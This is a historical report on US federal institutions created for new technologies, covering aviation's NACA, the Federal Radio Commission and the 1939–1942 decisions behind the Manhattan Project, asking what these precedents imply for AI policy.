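# The Manhattan Project and other precedents for new federal technology institutions, and what they say about AI policy

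## The question, and the examples of aviation and radio before 1940

The Manhattan Project was the secret US programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. It is the best-known case of Washington creating a federal institution for a new technology. A federal institution here means a body of the national government with its own mandate, whether an agency, a commission, a programme or a task force. Other examples, all created by Congress, are an advisory committee for aeronautics (1915), a radio commission (1927), the Atomic Energy Commission (1946) and the space agency NASA (1958).

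People who work on AI policy cite the atomic bomb far more often than the other precedents. Gibbons (2026) observes in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that analysts have compared AI with electricity, the Industrial Revolution and some fifty other things, but that the comparison with nuclear weapons seems to have won out. She gives two official examples. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach advanced AI first, and in February 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

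The argument behind the comparison with the Manhattan Project is roughly that Washington builds new institutions for a technology once a breakthrough seems near, as it did for the atomic bomb, so it will, or at least should, do the same for AI.

That argument mixes a historical claim, a forecast and a recommendation, and a reader can accept one without the others. The historical claim is about what past governments did and why, and can be checked against the record. The forecast also depends on whether the conditions that produced the earlier institutions hold for AI today. The recommendation requires a separate case that a new institution would be worth having, because a government may predictably create one that it would have done better without.

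Even the historical claim is harder to test than it looks, because people remember the institutions that were created and forget the failed proposals, which a fair test must also count. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of how scholars use the nuclear comparison, reports an idea from the historical studies that a transformative technology can open a brief window for ambitious proposals, most of which then fail.

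In this report, a technology is "near" when people whom decision-makers trust judge that it can be made to work within a few years. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020) sets a stricter standard, under which a technology is on the "runway" once researchers have made the key theoretical breakthroughs and can state the remaining problems well enough for a massively funded engineering project to solve them. Nuclear weapons met that standard by 1942, but in the paper's view, artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, had not met it by 2020.

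### Forms, jobs and legal instruments

Federal institutions come in several forms. An advisory committee is a group of experts, often part-time and unpaid, who study a subject and make recommendations. An agency is a standing body with its own staff and budget. An agency run by several members who decide by vote is usually called a "commission". A programme inside a department can draw on that department's money, lawyers and buildings, as the Manhattan Project drew on the Army's.

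A task force is even lighter, since officials keep their existing jobs and meet to work out a common position. President Donald Trump announced one, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October 2026 ("Super Intelligence" is his administration's term for AI in general). Its leaders are the director of national intelligence, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, a Pentagon under secretary and the head of the government's personnel office. They have 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the federal role in overseeing it, according to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026).

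Any of these bodies can build a technology itself, fund others to build it, regulate it, or coordinate the work of existing offices. Regulating means setting binding rules for what others may build or operate, and punishing breaches. A body's function matters more than its name. A precedent for a builder is weak evidence about a regulator, because a government that has shown it can pay for a laboratory has not shown that it will license private companies.

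It also matters whether a president acts alone or Congress passes a law. A president acting alone usually issues an executive order, a written directive to the executive branch. The Constitution does not mention such orders, and no statute gives presidents a general power to issue them. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), an introduction from the Congressional Research Service, the research staff of Congress, explains that the power is nevertheless considered inherent in the office. A valid order has the force of law until Congress, a court or a president undoes it.

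Presidents do revoke their predecessors' executive orders. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* gives an example from labour policy. Bill Clinton issued an order in February 1993, George W. Bush revoked it in February 2001, and Barack Obama revoked Bush's order in January 2009.

Presidents have often used executive orders to establish advisory committees, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders: Issuance, Modification, and Revocation*. An order can also redirect the work of officials who already answer to the president. It cannot appropriate money, and it cannot place a new duty on a private company unless the president is using a power that the Constitution or Congress has already granted. Congress can do both by statute, and can also create an agency that remains after the president who signed the law leaves office.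 But a statute needs enough votes to pass and time on Congress's crowded calendar.

Five questions make it possible to compare one episode with another:

- Who judged the technology near, and on what evidence?
- Which rival, or which harm, pressed the government to act?
- Who already held the technology?
- Did a president act by order, or Congress by statute?
- What money and what powers did the new body receive?

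### Aviation: from Kitty Hawk to a rider on a navy bill

Orville and Wilbur Wright made their first powered flight in December 1903, but Congress did not create a federal body for aeronautical research until March 1915. Alex Roland's *Model Research*, the official history of that body, completed for NASA in 1983, traces part of the delay to embarrassment. Nine days before the Wrights flew, Samuel Langley, the secretary of the Smithsonian Institution, had launched a piloted aircraft from a houseboat on the Potomac, and it crashed into the river. The government had put $50,000 into Langley's work, the press ridiculed it, and officials avoided anything that might remind the public of the money.

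The Wrights' success did not help the case for research either. They had worked out their design in a wind tunnel, but many Americans thought they were bicycle mechanics who had beaten a professor by cleverness. The armed services did not sign their first contract for an airplane until 1907, and received their first regular appropriation for aviation, $25,000 for the navy, in 1911.

Europeans drew a different conclusion from the same flights. France already had several aeronautical laboratories, including Gustave Eiffel's. The University of Göttingen opened one under the physicist Ludwig Prandtl in 1908, the year Wilbur Wright demonstrated his aircraft in Europe. In May 1909 the British prime minister, Herbert Asquith, announced a research centre at the National Physical Laboratory, and his government appointed an Advisory Committee for Aeronautics to supervise its work. Two months later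 Louis Blériot flew across the Channel, which gave Britain a military reason for the policy.

A small group of American enthusiasts found it humiliating, and possibly dangerous, that the Wright brothers' country trailed Europe in aviation. They wanted a national laboratory like those in Europe. Roland calls them true believers, and they needed that conviction because their attempts failed repeatedly between 1911 and 1914.

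In April 1911 they expected President William Howard Taft to endorse the plan at a banquet of the Aeronautical Society. Word got out that the Smithsonian would run the laboratory on the site of the National Bureau of Standards. A rear admiral protested that the navy could already study much of the problem in its model basin, a tank for testing ship hulls, since bodies move through water and air in nearly the same way. The navy then asked for all the work, the army refused to give up its share, and Taft never made the announcement.

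The next attempt ran into limits that Congress had placed on presidential commissions. Captain W. Irving Chambers, the navy's adviser on aviation, published a detailed proposal in 1912 and put the starting cost at $200,000. In December Taft, who had just lost the presidential election, appointed a commission of 19 men to consider it. But Congress had taken offence in 1909 at commissions that Theodore Roosevelt had created by executive order. A rider (an unrelated provision attached to a bill that has to pass) in an appropriations act now barred such commissions from spending public money or using government employees unless Congress approved.

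Taft's commission therefore needed a law to cover $5,000 of expenses. The Senate passed one, but in the House, James R. Mann of Illinois objected that the president had broken the law by appointing the commission. Another member said he would vote for a laboratory but not for a commission to find out whether the country needed one. The bill failed. A separate bill for the laboratory also failed, after members of the commission had quarrelled in the newspapers over who should run the laboratory.

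Charles Walcott, Langley's successor at the Smithsonian, tried to proceed without Congress. In 1913 he reopened Langley's laboratory with the institution's own funds and gave it an advisory committee that included government officials. By December he had learned that the same rider made this committee illegal. He asked Congress for $50,000, which would also have implied its approval. One member of the appropriations committee suspected that the request would lead to a great new bureau, and Walcott could hardly deny it, because the Smithsonian's own resolution mentioned a "Bureau organization". He disbanded the advisory committee in 1914.

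Walcott succeeded a few months later by asking for much less. War had broken out in Europe, and Congress was inclined to prepare for it. He now proposed a committee to supervise and coordinate research others were already doing. The proposal mentioned a laboratory only as something that might one day come under the committee's direction. Franklin D. Roosevelt, then acting secretary of the navy, endorsed the idea but wanted government members in control, so that no one could suspect commercial influence. The compromise was twelve unpaid members, seven from government and five from outside. The budget was $5,000 a year for five years, which the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *The National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA)* calls "low even for 1915".

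With the session about to end, Walcott had the text attached to the naval appropriations bill. Both houses passed the bill on 3 March 1915, the last day of that Congress, and President Woodrow Wilson signed it the same day. Roland doubts that more than a handful of members knew much about the amendment. The committee added "National" to its name at its first meeting in April. It hired one clerk, and by October it had approved a request for $85,000, of which $53,580 was for the laboratory its founders had wanted all along. The secretary of the navy, Josephus Daniels, refused to include the sum in his budget.

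NACA got its laboratories later, and its reputation came with them. Vannevar Bush used NACA as his model for a wartime research committee in 1940, and NACA became the core of NASA in 1958.

This case fits poorly with the claim that institutions appear when a breakthrough seems near. By 1915 powered flight had worked for eleven years, and private inventors and manufacturers held the technology. The open question was whether research would keep improving it, and the evidence on that was much the same in 1911, when the campaign failed, as in 1915, when it succeeded. Between those years the war began, and the size of the request and the legal vehicle changed. Enthusiasts cited foreign competition throughout, but for four years that argument was not enough. The committee that emerged had no power over anyone who built or flew an aircraft.

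### Radio: a regulator after the courts emptied the old law

Congress treated radio as a problem of safety and order. The Radio Act of August 1912, passed four months after the *Titanic* sank, required stations to give absolute priority to distress signals. The act also made it a crime to transmit across state lines without a licence from the secretary of commerce and labor, and reserved the wavelengths between 600 and 1,600 metres for the government. Its drafters were thinking of Morse code. A House committee compared the licences, which in effect registered who was on the air, to the papers the government issued to some 25,000 merchant ships.

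The act also required every licence to state that the president could close a station or hand it to a government department in war, public peril or disaster, with compensation for the owner. Wilson used this power when the United States entered the First World War in April 1917, and the Navy ran or closed private stations for the rest of the war. Owners had them back by 1920. The president could take over the whole industry by order because Congress had passed the law five years before it was needed, but the secretary of commerce had no comparable power in peacetime.

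That gap became serious with broadcasting. Engineers had been able to transmit the human voice since 1906, but Westinghouse's KDKA in Pittsburgh, usually counted as the first commercial broadcaster, went on the air on 2 November 1920, with the results of that day's elections. At the end of 1921 the Commerce Department had set aside only two wavelengths for broadcasts to the public, one for entertainment and one for market news and weather reports. By the end of 1922 the country had more than 500 stations. The department opened more wavelengths, but stations still drowned each other out.

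Herbert Hoover, the secretary of commerce, tried to manage the crowding by refusing some licences. The Intercity Radio Company, which sent telegraph messages between New York and other cities, lost its licence in November 1921 because Hoover could find no wavelength that would keep it from interfering with other stations. The company took him to court, and in *Hoover v. Intercity Radio Co* (1923) the appeals court in Washington ordered him to issue the company a licence. The judges held that Congress itself had meant to regulate radio and had left the secretary no discretion over who got a licence, though he could still choose the wavelength that would cause the least interference.

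Hoover did not want this weakness in his own department. In an article for the magazine *Radio Broadcast*, he called the state of radio "simply intolerable" and asked for legislation. A series of conferences failed to solve the interference problem, according to *Hoover v. Intercity Radio Co., Inc*, a set of case notes from Bethel University. Meanwhile, he kept assigning wavelengths and broadcasting hours until a broadcaster tested his authority to do so.

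The Zenith Radio Corporation was licensed to use the 332.4-metre wavelength near Chicago only on Thursday nights from ten to midnight, and only when General Electric's station in Denver did not want the time. In December 1925 Zenith broadcast at other hours on another wavelength. The government prosecuted, and Zenith won even though it did not dispute the facts. In *United States v. Zenith Radio Corporation* (1926) Judge Wilkerson ruled that Congress had withheld from the secretary any power to add regulations to those in the act. He also asked by what standard the secretary was supposed to divide time between Zenith and General Electric, and the government could not answer from the text. If Congress had set no standard, the government's reading of the act might make it unconstitutional.

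A trial judge's ruling in a criminal case might not have settled the matter nationally, but the acting attorney general, William Donovan, soon reached the same conclusion. Hoover now had to license every applicant, without being able to enforce a frequency, a power limit or a schedule. Broadcasters scrambled for the better channels, built new stations and began to claim wavelengths as their property. The Federal Judicial Center's *Early Radio in the Federal Courts* describes the result as chaos on the airwaves. In December 1926 Congress passed a stopgap resolution that shortened licences and made applicants waive any claim to own a wavelength.

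The Radio Act followed in February 1927. It created the Federal Radio Commission, which could grant licences for up to three years, assign frequencies, limit power and fix hours of operation. The commission was to base its decisions on whether a licence would serve the "public interest, convenience, or necessity". The phrase is vague, but it supplied the kind of standard that Wilkerson had looked for and not found. The act was less specific about money. According to the text in the Library of Congress, it made the Commerce Department's existing radio appropriations available for the new work and authorised Congress to vote whatever further sums might be necessary.

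By then commercial broadcasting was more than six years old. As with aviation, private people had made the breakthrough in public and at modest cost, and no official had needed to predict it. But the pressure to act came from a domestic problem rather than from a foreign laboratory threatening to get ahead. Anyone with a receiver could hear the interference, and broadcasters could not end it by competing harder, because each new station made it worse. Regulation also required Congress to act. Hoover had tried for years to regulate under a weak statute, and the courts had shown him how little authority it gave him.

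The commission used its powers quickly. In May 1928 it told 164 of the country's more than 600 stations that they would lose their licences unless they could show that they served the public interest, and more than 60 went off the air. NACA never took comparable action against an aircraft maker. Some broadcasters appealed, but judges mostly deferred to the commission after Congress narrowed the scope of judicial review in 1930. By 1938, according to the Federal Judicial Center, one expert rated the chances of a successful appeal as "infinitesimal". The appeals court had set aside the commission's findings only once in the previous seven years.

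The commission lasted seven years. The Communications Act of June 1934 replaced it with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which took over radio licensing and also gained authority over interstate communication by wire.

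## How the United States decided to build an atomic bomb, 1939–1942

The physicists who approached President Franklin D. Roosevelt in 1939 had no working technology to show him, whereas members of Congress who debated aviation and radio could watch a flight or switch on a receiver. Nobody had produced a nuclear chain reaction or knew whether a bomb was possible. Roosevelt approved a small study that October, and in December 1942 he approved full-scale plants to make the explosive material. For most of the time between those approvals, the decision depended on calculations about a metal that no laboratory could yet supply in useful amounts.

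### Fission, chain reactions and critical mass

In fission, a neutron splits a uranium nucleus into two pieces of similar size, releasing a large amount of energy and two or so new neutrons. If those neutrons split other nuclei, which release more neutrons, a chain reaction follows. Some neutrons always escape through the surface of the uranium, and a small lump loses too many to keep the reaction going. A larger lump loses a smaller share because it has less surface for its volume. The critical mass is the amount of uranium at which fission produces just enough neutrons to replace those lost.

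Natural uranium consists almost entirely of uranium-238. Only about one atom in 140 is uranium-235, which has three fewer neutrons. The two forms, or isotopes, behave identically in chemical reactions, so separating them depends on their slight difference in weight. By March 1940, physicists at Columbia University and the University of Minnesota had shown that uranium-235 was the isotope that slow neutrons split, according to *The Manhattan Project*, the Energy Department's short history of the bomb (Gosling 1999).

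That result suggested that uranium could be a source of power, but not necessarily a weapon. A reaction that relies on slow neutrons takes so long that the uranium heats up and expands, and neutrons escape before much of it has split, so a bomb needs fast neutrons. Experimenters could not test whether fast neutrons would sustain a chain reaction in uranium-235 because they had no separated samples of the isotope.

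### Szilard's secrecy campaign

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had worried about such a weapon since before the discovery of fission. He patented the nuclear chain reaction in 1934, with explosives in mind, and by 1936 he had persuaded the British War Office to keep the patent secret, according to the research group AI Impacts. Most leading physicists thought the prospect remote. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford called hopes of useful atomic energy "moonshine", and Albert Einstein and Niels Bohr were also doubtful. They were judging by experiments that fired positively charged particles at nuclei, which repel them because nuclei are also positively charged. Neutrons have no charge, so nuclei don't repel them in this way.

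Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered fission in Berlin in December 1938. Bohr brought the news to the United States the following month. Szilard, by then a refugee in New York, urged other physicists to keep their fission research secret because he feared German scientists would use it.

For more than a year the campaign had little visible effect. The Columbia and Minnesota groups published their results on uranium-235 in the *Physical Review* in March and April 1940. That March, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two physicists in Britain, noted that all the theoretical data needed to think of a bomb had already been published. American publication on uranium stopped only after June 1940, when Vannevar Bush, head of a new federal research committee, blocked it.

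Katja Grace examined Szilard's record in a 72-page study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI. MIRI's *New report* (2015) explains that people had cited Szilard as someone who foresaw a disruptive technology years ahead and successfully reduced its dangers, and that MIRI wanted to know whether this was true. Grace concluded that his success was at best limited or ambiguous, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*. She thought his secrecy efforts probably contributed to later censorship and made physicists more aware of how others might use their work.

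The dates support that modest conclusion. Szilard may have prepared physicists to accept restrictions, but it took Bush, an official with authority over federal research, to impose them. Bush also barred foreign-born scientists, including Szilard, from his uranium committee.

### Einstein's letter and the first $6,000

Szilard had more success getting the president's attention. He helped Einstein draft a letter to Roosevelt, which Einstein signed on 2 August 1939. Einstein wrote that recent research made it probable that a chain reaction in uranium could produce large amounts of power, but he called "extremely powerful bombs" only conceivable. He believed the German government was supporting such research and urged Washington to do the same.

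Alexander Sachs, a Wall Street economist who advised Roosevelt informally, presented Einstein's letter on 11 October, almost six weeks after Germany had invaded Poland. The president was noncommittal at first and wondered where the money would come from. Sachs persuaded him over breakfast the next morning. On 19 October Roosevelt wrote to Einstein that he had set up a committee to study uranium.

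Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards, chaired this Uranium Committee, which also included an army officer and a navy officer. It "met very informally", according to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the government's 1945 account of the project. The committee's first report, on 1 November 1939, mentioned both atomic power and an atomic bomb as possibilities and recommended buying four tons of graphite and fifty tons of uranium oxide for experiments. In February 1940 came the first federal money, $6,000, which was slightly more than NACA's annual budget in 1915.

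The materials were for Enrico Fermi and Szilard at Columbia, who hoped to produce a chain reaction in a "pile", a large stack of natural uranium and graphite. The graphite would slow the neutrons. Fermi was confident the pile would work, but in 1939 he saw "little likelihood of an atomic bomb". A pile might power a ship, but it would be far too big to drop from an aircraft.

A usable bomb required concentrated uranium-235, and the prospects for obtaining it were poor. Nier had separated tiny samples by sending charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, which bends the path of the lighter atoms more. Gosling calculates that a single 1940 instrument would have taken 27,000 years to collect one gram. University laboratories did most of the research in 1939 and 1940, largely with money from private foundations.

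### A research committee that did not depend on the bomb

The next institutional step came from Bush, the president of the Carnegie Institution, and had little to do with uranium. He wanted the government to organise scientists for a war that he expected the United States to join. He won over Harry Hopkins, Roosevelt's closest adviser, and cleared the plan with the armed forces. In June 1940, with France about to fall, he took it to Roosevelt, who approved it in less than ten minutes.

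The resulting National Defense Research Committee (NDRC) worked on radar, anti-submarine warfare and fuses that explode a shell near its target. It also absorbed the Uranium Committee, which lost its military members and gained funding from outside the armed forces. Briggs stayed on as its chairman. Bush allocated funds for research on isotope separation and the chain reaction for the rest of the year, but he had not yet seen evidence that a bomb could affect the war.

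In June 1941, after Bush lobbied for stronger powers, Roosevelt issued an executive order creating the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD). Bush ran it and reported directly to Roosevelt. According to the Department of Energy, he saw the OSRD as a way to connect research with weapons production. James Conant, the president of Harvard, took over the NDRC, which became an advisory body within the new office. The uranium group was renamed the S-1 Section.

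When convincing figures for a bomb arrived in July 1941, the president already had a science office, and its head had access to him. The fall of France and the wider war explain both reforms better than any belief that an atomic bomb was near.

### The British find a much smaller bomb

The British estimate began with Frisch and Peierls, refugees from Nazism working at the University of Birmingham. Earlier discussions had assumed a bomb would need tons of uranium. In *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, Frisch and Peierls (1940) instead asked what would happen in a lump of nearly pure uranium-235.

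Frisch and Peierls's estimate of the critical mass depended on the cross-section of the uranium-235 nucleus, meaning the size of the target it presents to a neutron. They had no measurement for fast neutrons, so they argued from theory that almost every collision would cause fission and assumed a value of 10⁻²³ square centimetres. At that value, a neutron would travel 2.6 centimetres on average before splitting a nucleus. The critical radius was 0.8 times that distance, or 2.1 centimetres. A sphere of that size would weigh only 600 grams, and they suggested about one kilogram for a bomb.

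They also worked out how much energy the bomb would release. Fast neutrons would cause new fissions within a few billionths of a second, whereas slow neutrons would take about a ten-thousandth of a second. A sphere of nearly five kilograms would release about a tenth of its available energy, equal to several thousand tons of dynamite, before it blew apart and the reaction stopped. A one-kilogram bomb would release about 1/500 as much.

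*Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024) describes the memorandum's analysis as fundamentally sound but its estimate of the critical mass as far too low. Much of the error came from assuming too large a cross-section. In Frisch and Peierls's calculation, the critical radius is inversely proportional to the cross-section, and the mass is proportional to the cube of the radius, so a cross-section one-third as large makes the critical mass 27 times greater. An American committee in 1941 used cross-sections between about a third and a twentieth of theirs.

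In a companion paper for non-specialists, Frisch and Peierls admitted that they had no information that anyone in Germany had thought of the same weapon, but they considered it quite conceivable because the underlying data were public. They argued that no shelter would protect people on a large scale and that the best reply to a German bomb would be the threat of a similar one. They therefore thought the possibility of a German programme was reason enough for Britain to start at once, even if it never meant to use the bomb first.

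The British government set up a committee, codenamed MAUD, to investigate. Its members began "with more skepticism than belief", they wrote in *Report by M.A.U.D. Committee on the Use of Uranium for a Bomb* (1941). By July 1941 they had concluded that 25 pounds (about 11 kilograms) of uranium-235 would make a bomb as destructive as 1,800 tons of TNT, and that a bomber could carry it. Industrial advisers thought the material for the first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943, barring major unforeseen difficulties.

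The MAUD Committee also described how to make the material by gaseous diffusion, which pumps a uranium gas repeatedly through very fine barriers that the lighter molecules pass through slightly more easily. A plant producing about a kilogram a day, enough for three bombs a month, would cost around £5 million. The committee conceded that nobody could test the bomb's principle on a small scale, because an amount below the critical mass does not explode, but it still thought its estimate good enough to justify going ahead.

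### Three American reviews in 1941

Before those conclusions reached Washington, impatience was already growing there. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley, wanted uranium research to move much faster. Glenn Seaborg's work at the laboratory gave him a new reason. In February 1941 Seaborg identified plutonium, an element that forms when uranium-238 absorbs a neutron and then decays. By May Seaborg had found that its main isotope was 1.7 times as likely as uranium-235 to undergo fission. A pile might therefore turn plentiful uranium-238 into bomb material, which chemists could extract without separating isotopes.

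Karl Compton, a physicist working on radar for the NDRC, passed Lawrence's views to Bush, complaining that the British were ahead and that Briggs was "by nature slow, conservative, methodical". Bush made Lawrence an adviser to Briggs and asked the National Academy of Sciences for an independent review. Karl Compton's brother Arthur, a physicist at the University of Chicago, chaired the review.

Compton's committee met on 30 April and 5 May to consider the military uses of fission. *Report of the Uranium Committee*, his report of 17 May to the Academy's president, listed radioactive material to drop on an enemy by 1943, a power source for ships in three or four years, and a bomb of enormous power, certainly not before 1945. It discussed a bomb only in terms of slow neutrons, so it gave no estimate for the fast reaction that Frisch and Peierls had described a year earlier.

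Bush then asked for an engineering assessment. On 11 July a reconstituted committee endorsed the May report and supported further research for scientific reasons, but could not promise any immediate application. Neither review gave Bush the evidence he wanted that the work would be useful in a war the country might soon enter. The May forecast of no bomb before 1945 was correct, but it gave him little reason to favour uranium over other war research.

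The MAUD draft reached Bush and Conant a few days after the July review. Gosling calls this the turning point in the American effort, because distinguished scientists had now set out specific plans for producing a bomb within about two years. Bush and Conant strengthened the uranium section, putting Fermi in charge of theory and Harold Urey in charge of isotope separation. Bush also sent Compton's committee back to work, this time to calculate a bomb's critical mass and destructive effect.

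The National Academy of Sciences (1941) committee delivered that third review on 6 November. It wrote that a fission bomb seemed "as sure as any untried prediction based upon theory and experiment can be". Its estimates of the mass of uranium-235 a bomb would need spanned a fifty-fold range, mainly because nobody had measured the fast-neutron cross-section well. The committee estimated that a bomb would release between 1 and 5 per cent of the fission energy, and assumed that much of this would become heat rather than blast.

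The British and American figures for a uranium-235 bomb compare as follows.

| Estimate | Uranium-235 required | Destructive effect | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frisch and Peierls, March 1940 | 600 g critical mass; about 1 kg for a bomb | Several thousand tons of dynamite from 5 kg | Several months at best to separate the uranium |
| MAUD Committee, July 1941 | 25 lb (about 11 kg) | 1,800 tons of TNT | Material for the first bomb by the end of 1943 |
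| National Academy of Sciences, November 1941 | 2 to 100 kg | About 30 tons of TNT per kg | Three or four years with all possible effort |

The American estimate of the damage per kilogram was less than a fifth of the MAUD figure. The Americans also correctly expected a longer wait. The United States bombed Hiroshima three years and nine months after the November review. The projection that did the most to persuade Bush was too optimistic by more than a year.

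But the two committees agreed on the points that mattered most for a decision: a fast reaction in uranium-235 would probably work, an aircraft could probably carry the bomb, and industry could separate enough uranium-235 at a price a large government could pay. Compton's committee estimated that the separation plant would cost $50 million to $100 million and that other costs would be about $30 million. It warned that within a few years such bombs might determine which country had military superiority.

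### The decision of October 1941

On 9 October 1941, four weeks before the November review provided American figures, Bush met Roosevelt and Vice President Henry Wallace. He summarised the British findings, discussed the cost and duration of a bomb project, and stressed how uncertain it all was.

Roosevelt told Bush to move as fast as possible and to find out whether a bomb could be built and at what cost, according to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*. Bush could ask the army about construction, but he needed further permission to begin production. The president said he could find the money and asked for a draft letter to open discussions with the British government at the highest level.

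The decision was to investigate a bomb urgently and leave production for later approval. Bush sent the November review to Roosevelt on the 27th. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December, and the United States was soon at war with Germany as well. Roosevelt returned the report on 19 January 1942 with a handwritten "OK" and the advice "I think you had best keep this in your own safe".

In December Bush moved the uranium work from the NDRC to his own supervision to get a quick decision on production plants. Urey, Lawrence and Arthur Compton each led part of the research, and Eger Murphree, a chemical engineer from Standard Oil, led the engineering. General policy passed to a small group that included Wallace, Secretary of War Henry Stimson and the army chief of staff, George Marshall. The group approved the new arrangements on 16 December. Two days later the S-1 committee gave Lawrence $400,000,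 more than sixty times the first federal outlay on uranium.

### From the laboratory to the Army

On 9 March 1942 Bush told the president that new calculations suggested a bomb might need less material than expected and release its energy more efficiently. Lawrence was producing enriched samples by the electromagnetic method, and Bush thought a bomb was possible in 1944 if everyone hurried. In his covering letter, *Bush's Letter to Roosevelt* (1942), he traced this work to the president's instructions of the previous October.

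Roosevelt replied two days later, in *Roosevelt's Memo to Bush* (1942), that time was "very much of the essence". He did not object to handing the work to the War Department, as long as Bush was certain it could maintain absolute secrecy.

The scientists still could not tell which route to a bomb would succeed. Besides gaseous diffusion and Lawrence's electromagnetic method, they were considering the centrifuge, which spins a uranium gas so that the heavier isotope moves outward, and the pile, which would make plutonium. In peacetime they might have waited for a clear favourite, but on 23 May the S-1 leaders recommended building pilot plants for all four and planning for full production. This began a crash programme, a government effort that saves time by funding several technical routes at once and building before the research is finished.

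A scientific committee did not have the resources to build factories on this scale. The Army Corps of Engineers knew how to build them, and placing the work inside the armed forces would help keep it secret. Under the arrangement Bush negotiated, the Corps took over engineering, materials and the choice of sites, with about $54 million of the proposed budget for 1943. The S-1 committee kept about $30 million for university research and pilot plants. The Army formally established the Manhattan Engineer District on 13 August 1942.

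The transfer did not immediately speed up the work. Colonel James Marshall, the first officer in charge, put off buying a production site in Tennessee while the scientists pressed him to proceed. On 17 September the Army put Leslie Groves, an engineer who had overseen construction of the Pentagon, in command of the whole project. Within two days he had moved to acquire the site and obtained a higher priority for scarce materials. A Military Policy Committee, with members from the Army, the Navy and the OSRD, linked him to the scientists.

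Some of the technical news that autumn was bad. Robert Oppenheimer's group of theorists at Berkeley concluded that a bomb would need about twice as much material as they had estimated six months earlier. The chemical company DuPont, which Groves wanted for the plutonium work, judged that mass production by 1945 was the best case, and unlikely. British scientists questioned whether the pile would yield plutonium at all. Similar doubts had kept the project small in 1941, but this time Groves had the doubts about plutonium checked and continued with the project.

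On 12 November the Military Policy Committee dropped the centrifuge, whose test models kept breaking down. It sent the other three methods to full-scale construction without pilot plants. On 1 December Groves instructed DuPont to begin designing and building the plutonium works, before anyone had achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. Fermi's pile produced the first one the next afternoon, in a racket court under a Chicago sports stadium.

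In *Present Status and Future Program*, Bush (1942) asked the president to request at least $315 million from Congress early in 1943. Roosevelt approved the construction programme on 28 December, when its projected cost was about $500 million. Gosling calls this approval inevitable given earlier commitments. That may be too strong, since officials had cancelled the centrifuge, which shows they would still abandon a failing method. But by the end of 1942 they had stopped arguing about whether to try for a bomb and were arguing about which plants to build.

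### Why the project grew so quickly after 1941

Fear of Germany runs through Einstein's letter of 1939, but for two years it led only to modest research grants. The evidence behind the fear was thin. In April 1941 a physicist at Princeton passed on a message that many German physicists were working intensively on a uranium bomb. The MAUD Committee knew that Germany had gone to great trouble to obtain heavy water, which is useful in nuclear reactors, but considered it of little value for a wartime bomb. German scientists were little closer to a weapon at the end of the war than at the start, but the Allies did not learn how little progress they had made until 1944.

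The fear had more effect once new estimates made a bomb look feasible in 1941, because delay then seemed dangerous. In 1939 even Fermi could see no clear way to make a bomb, and Briggs's committee spent its money on a pile that might have been useful only for power. The MAUD report gave Washington an estimate of the material needed, a method of producing it, and a completion date within the likely length of the war. American confirmation came after Roosevelt's instructions of 9 October, so it can't explain them, but it persuaded Bush to seek the formal approval that followed.

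The influence of British pressure is hard to separate from that of the British estimates. The Frisch–Peierls calculation was sixteen months old when the MAUD draft reached Bush. Americans had been in touch with the MAUD Committee since the autumn of 1940, but those contacts had not redirected American research. The committee's report said that most of the American effort still went into producing energy, and the committee wanted to send some of its members to the United States so that both countries would work on developing the bomb. According to the Nuclear Museum, the report was the proof Bush and Conant had been waiting for. Within three months, Bush had taken its findings to the president.

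In *Proposed Conversation with Bush*, Szilard (1944) blamed the slow start on administrators, who he said had taken a mistaken attitude toward the scientists whose discoveries made the work possible and had thrown away an early American lead. He had a personal grievance, and he overestimated what anyone could have built in 1939. But the comparison with Britain partly supports him. Two refugees wrote the memorandum that led to the MAUD Committee, while Bush barred refugees from the American committee.

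The surviving evidence on motives has limits. Smyth warned that the written records often left out plutonium and even the bomb itself for security reasons. *The New World* (Hewlett and Anderson, 1962), the fullest official account, drew on classified files, but the Atomic Energy Commission employed Hewlett as its historian, and its officials could alter the text.

The dates are more certain, and they suggest that Pearl Harbor can explain only part of the decision. Before the attack, Roosevelt had created the OSRD, ordered a rapid investigation of the bomb, allowed Bush to consult the army and offered to find the money. Compton's committee had confirmed the main British conclusions. The large grants, the decision to pursue four methods at once, the transfer to the Army and permission to build factories all came after the attack. Without American entry into the war, the research would probably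 have continued, because Roosevelt had already approved it. It is much less certain that he would have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on unproven plants, since in October 1941 he had deliberately left that question open.

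## How the Manhattan Project was run and what it cost, 1942–1945

In December 1942, Roosevelt approved a programme that called for factories whose designs were unfinished, on a site in Tennessee that the Army had only begun to clear. Eighteen months later, the programme employed more than 125,000 people. The Army's Manhattan District worked in many ways like a large construction company, according to the Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010). It bought land, let contracts, hired workers and built houses for them. Unlike such a company, it secretly invested hundreds of millions of dollars in untried processes.

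### A general, a committee of three and the contractors

Groves ran the project from an office in Washington. From the summer of 1943 his deputy, Kenneth Nichols, commanded the District's headquarters in Tennessee. The Military Policy Committee, made up of Bush (with Conant as his alternate), an admiral and a general, oversaw Groves. The original plan was for nine members, but Groves argued for three because he could easily keep three people informed and get their advice, according to bbnotes' *Book Summaries*, an unsigned digest of his memoir.

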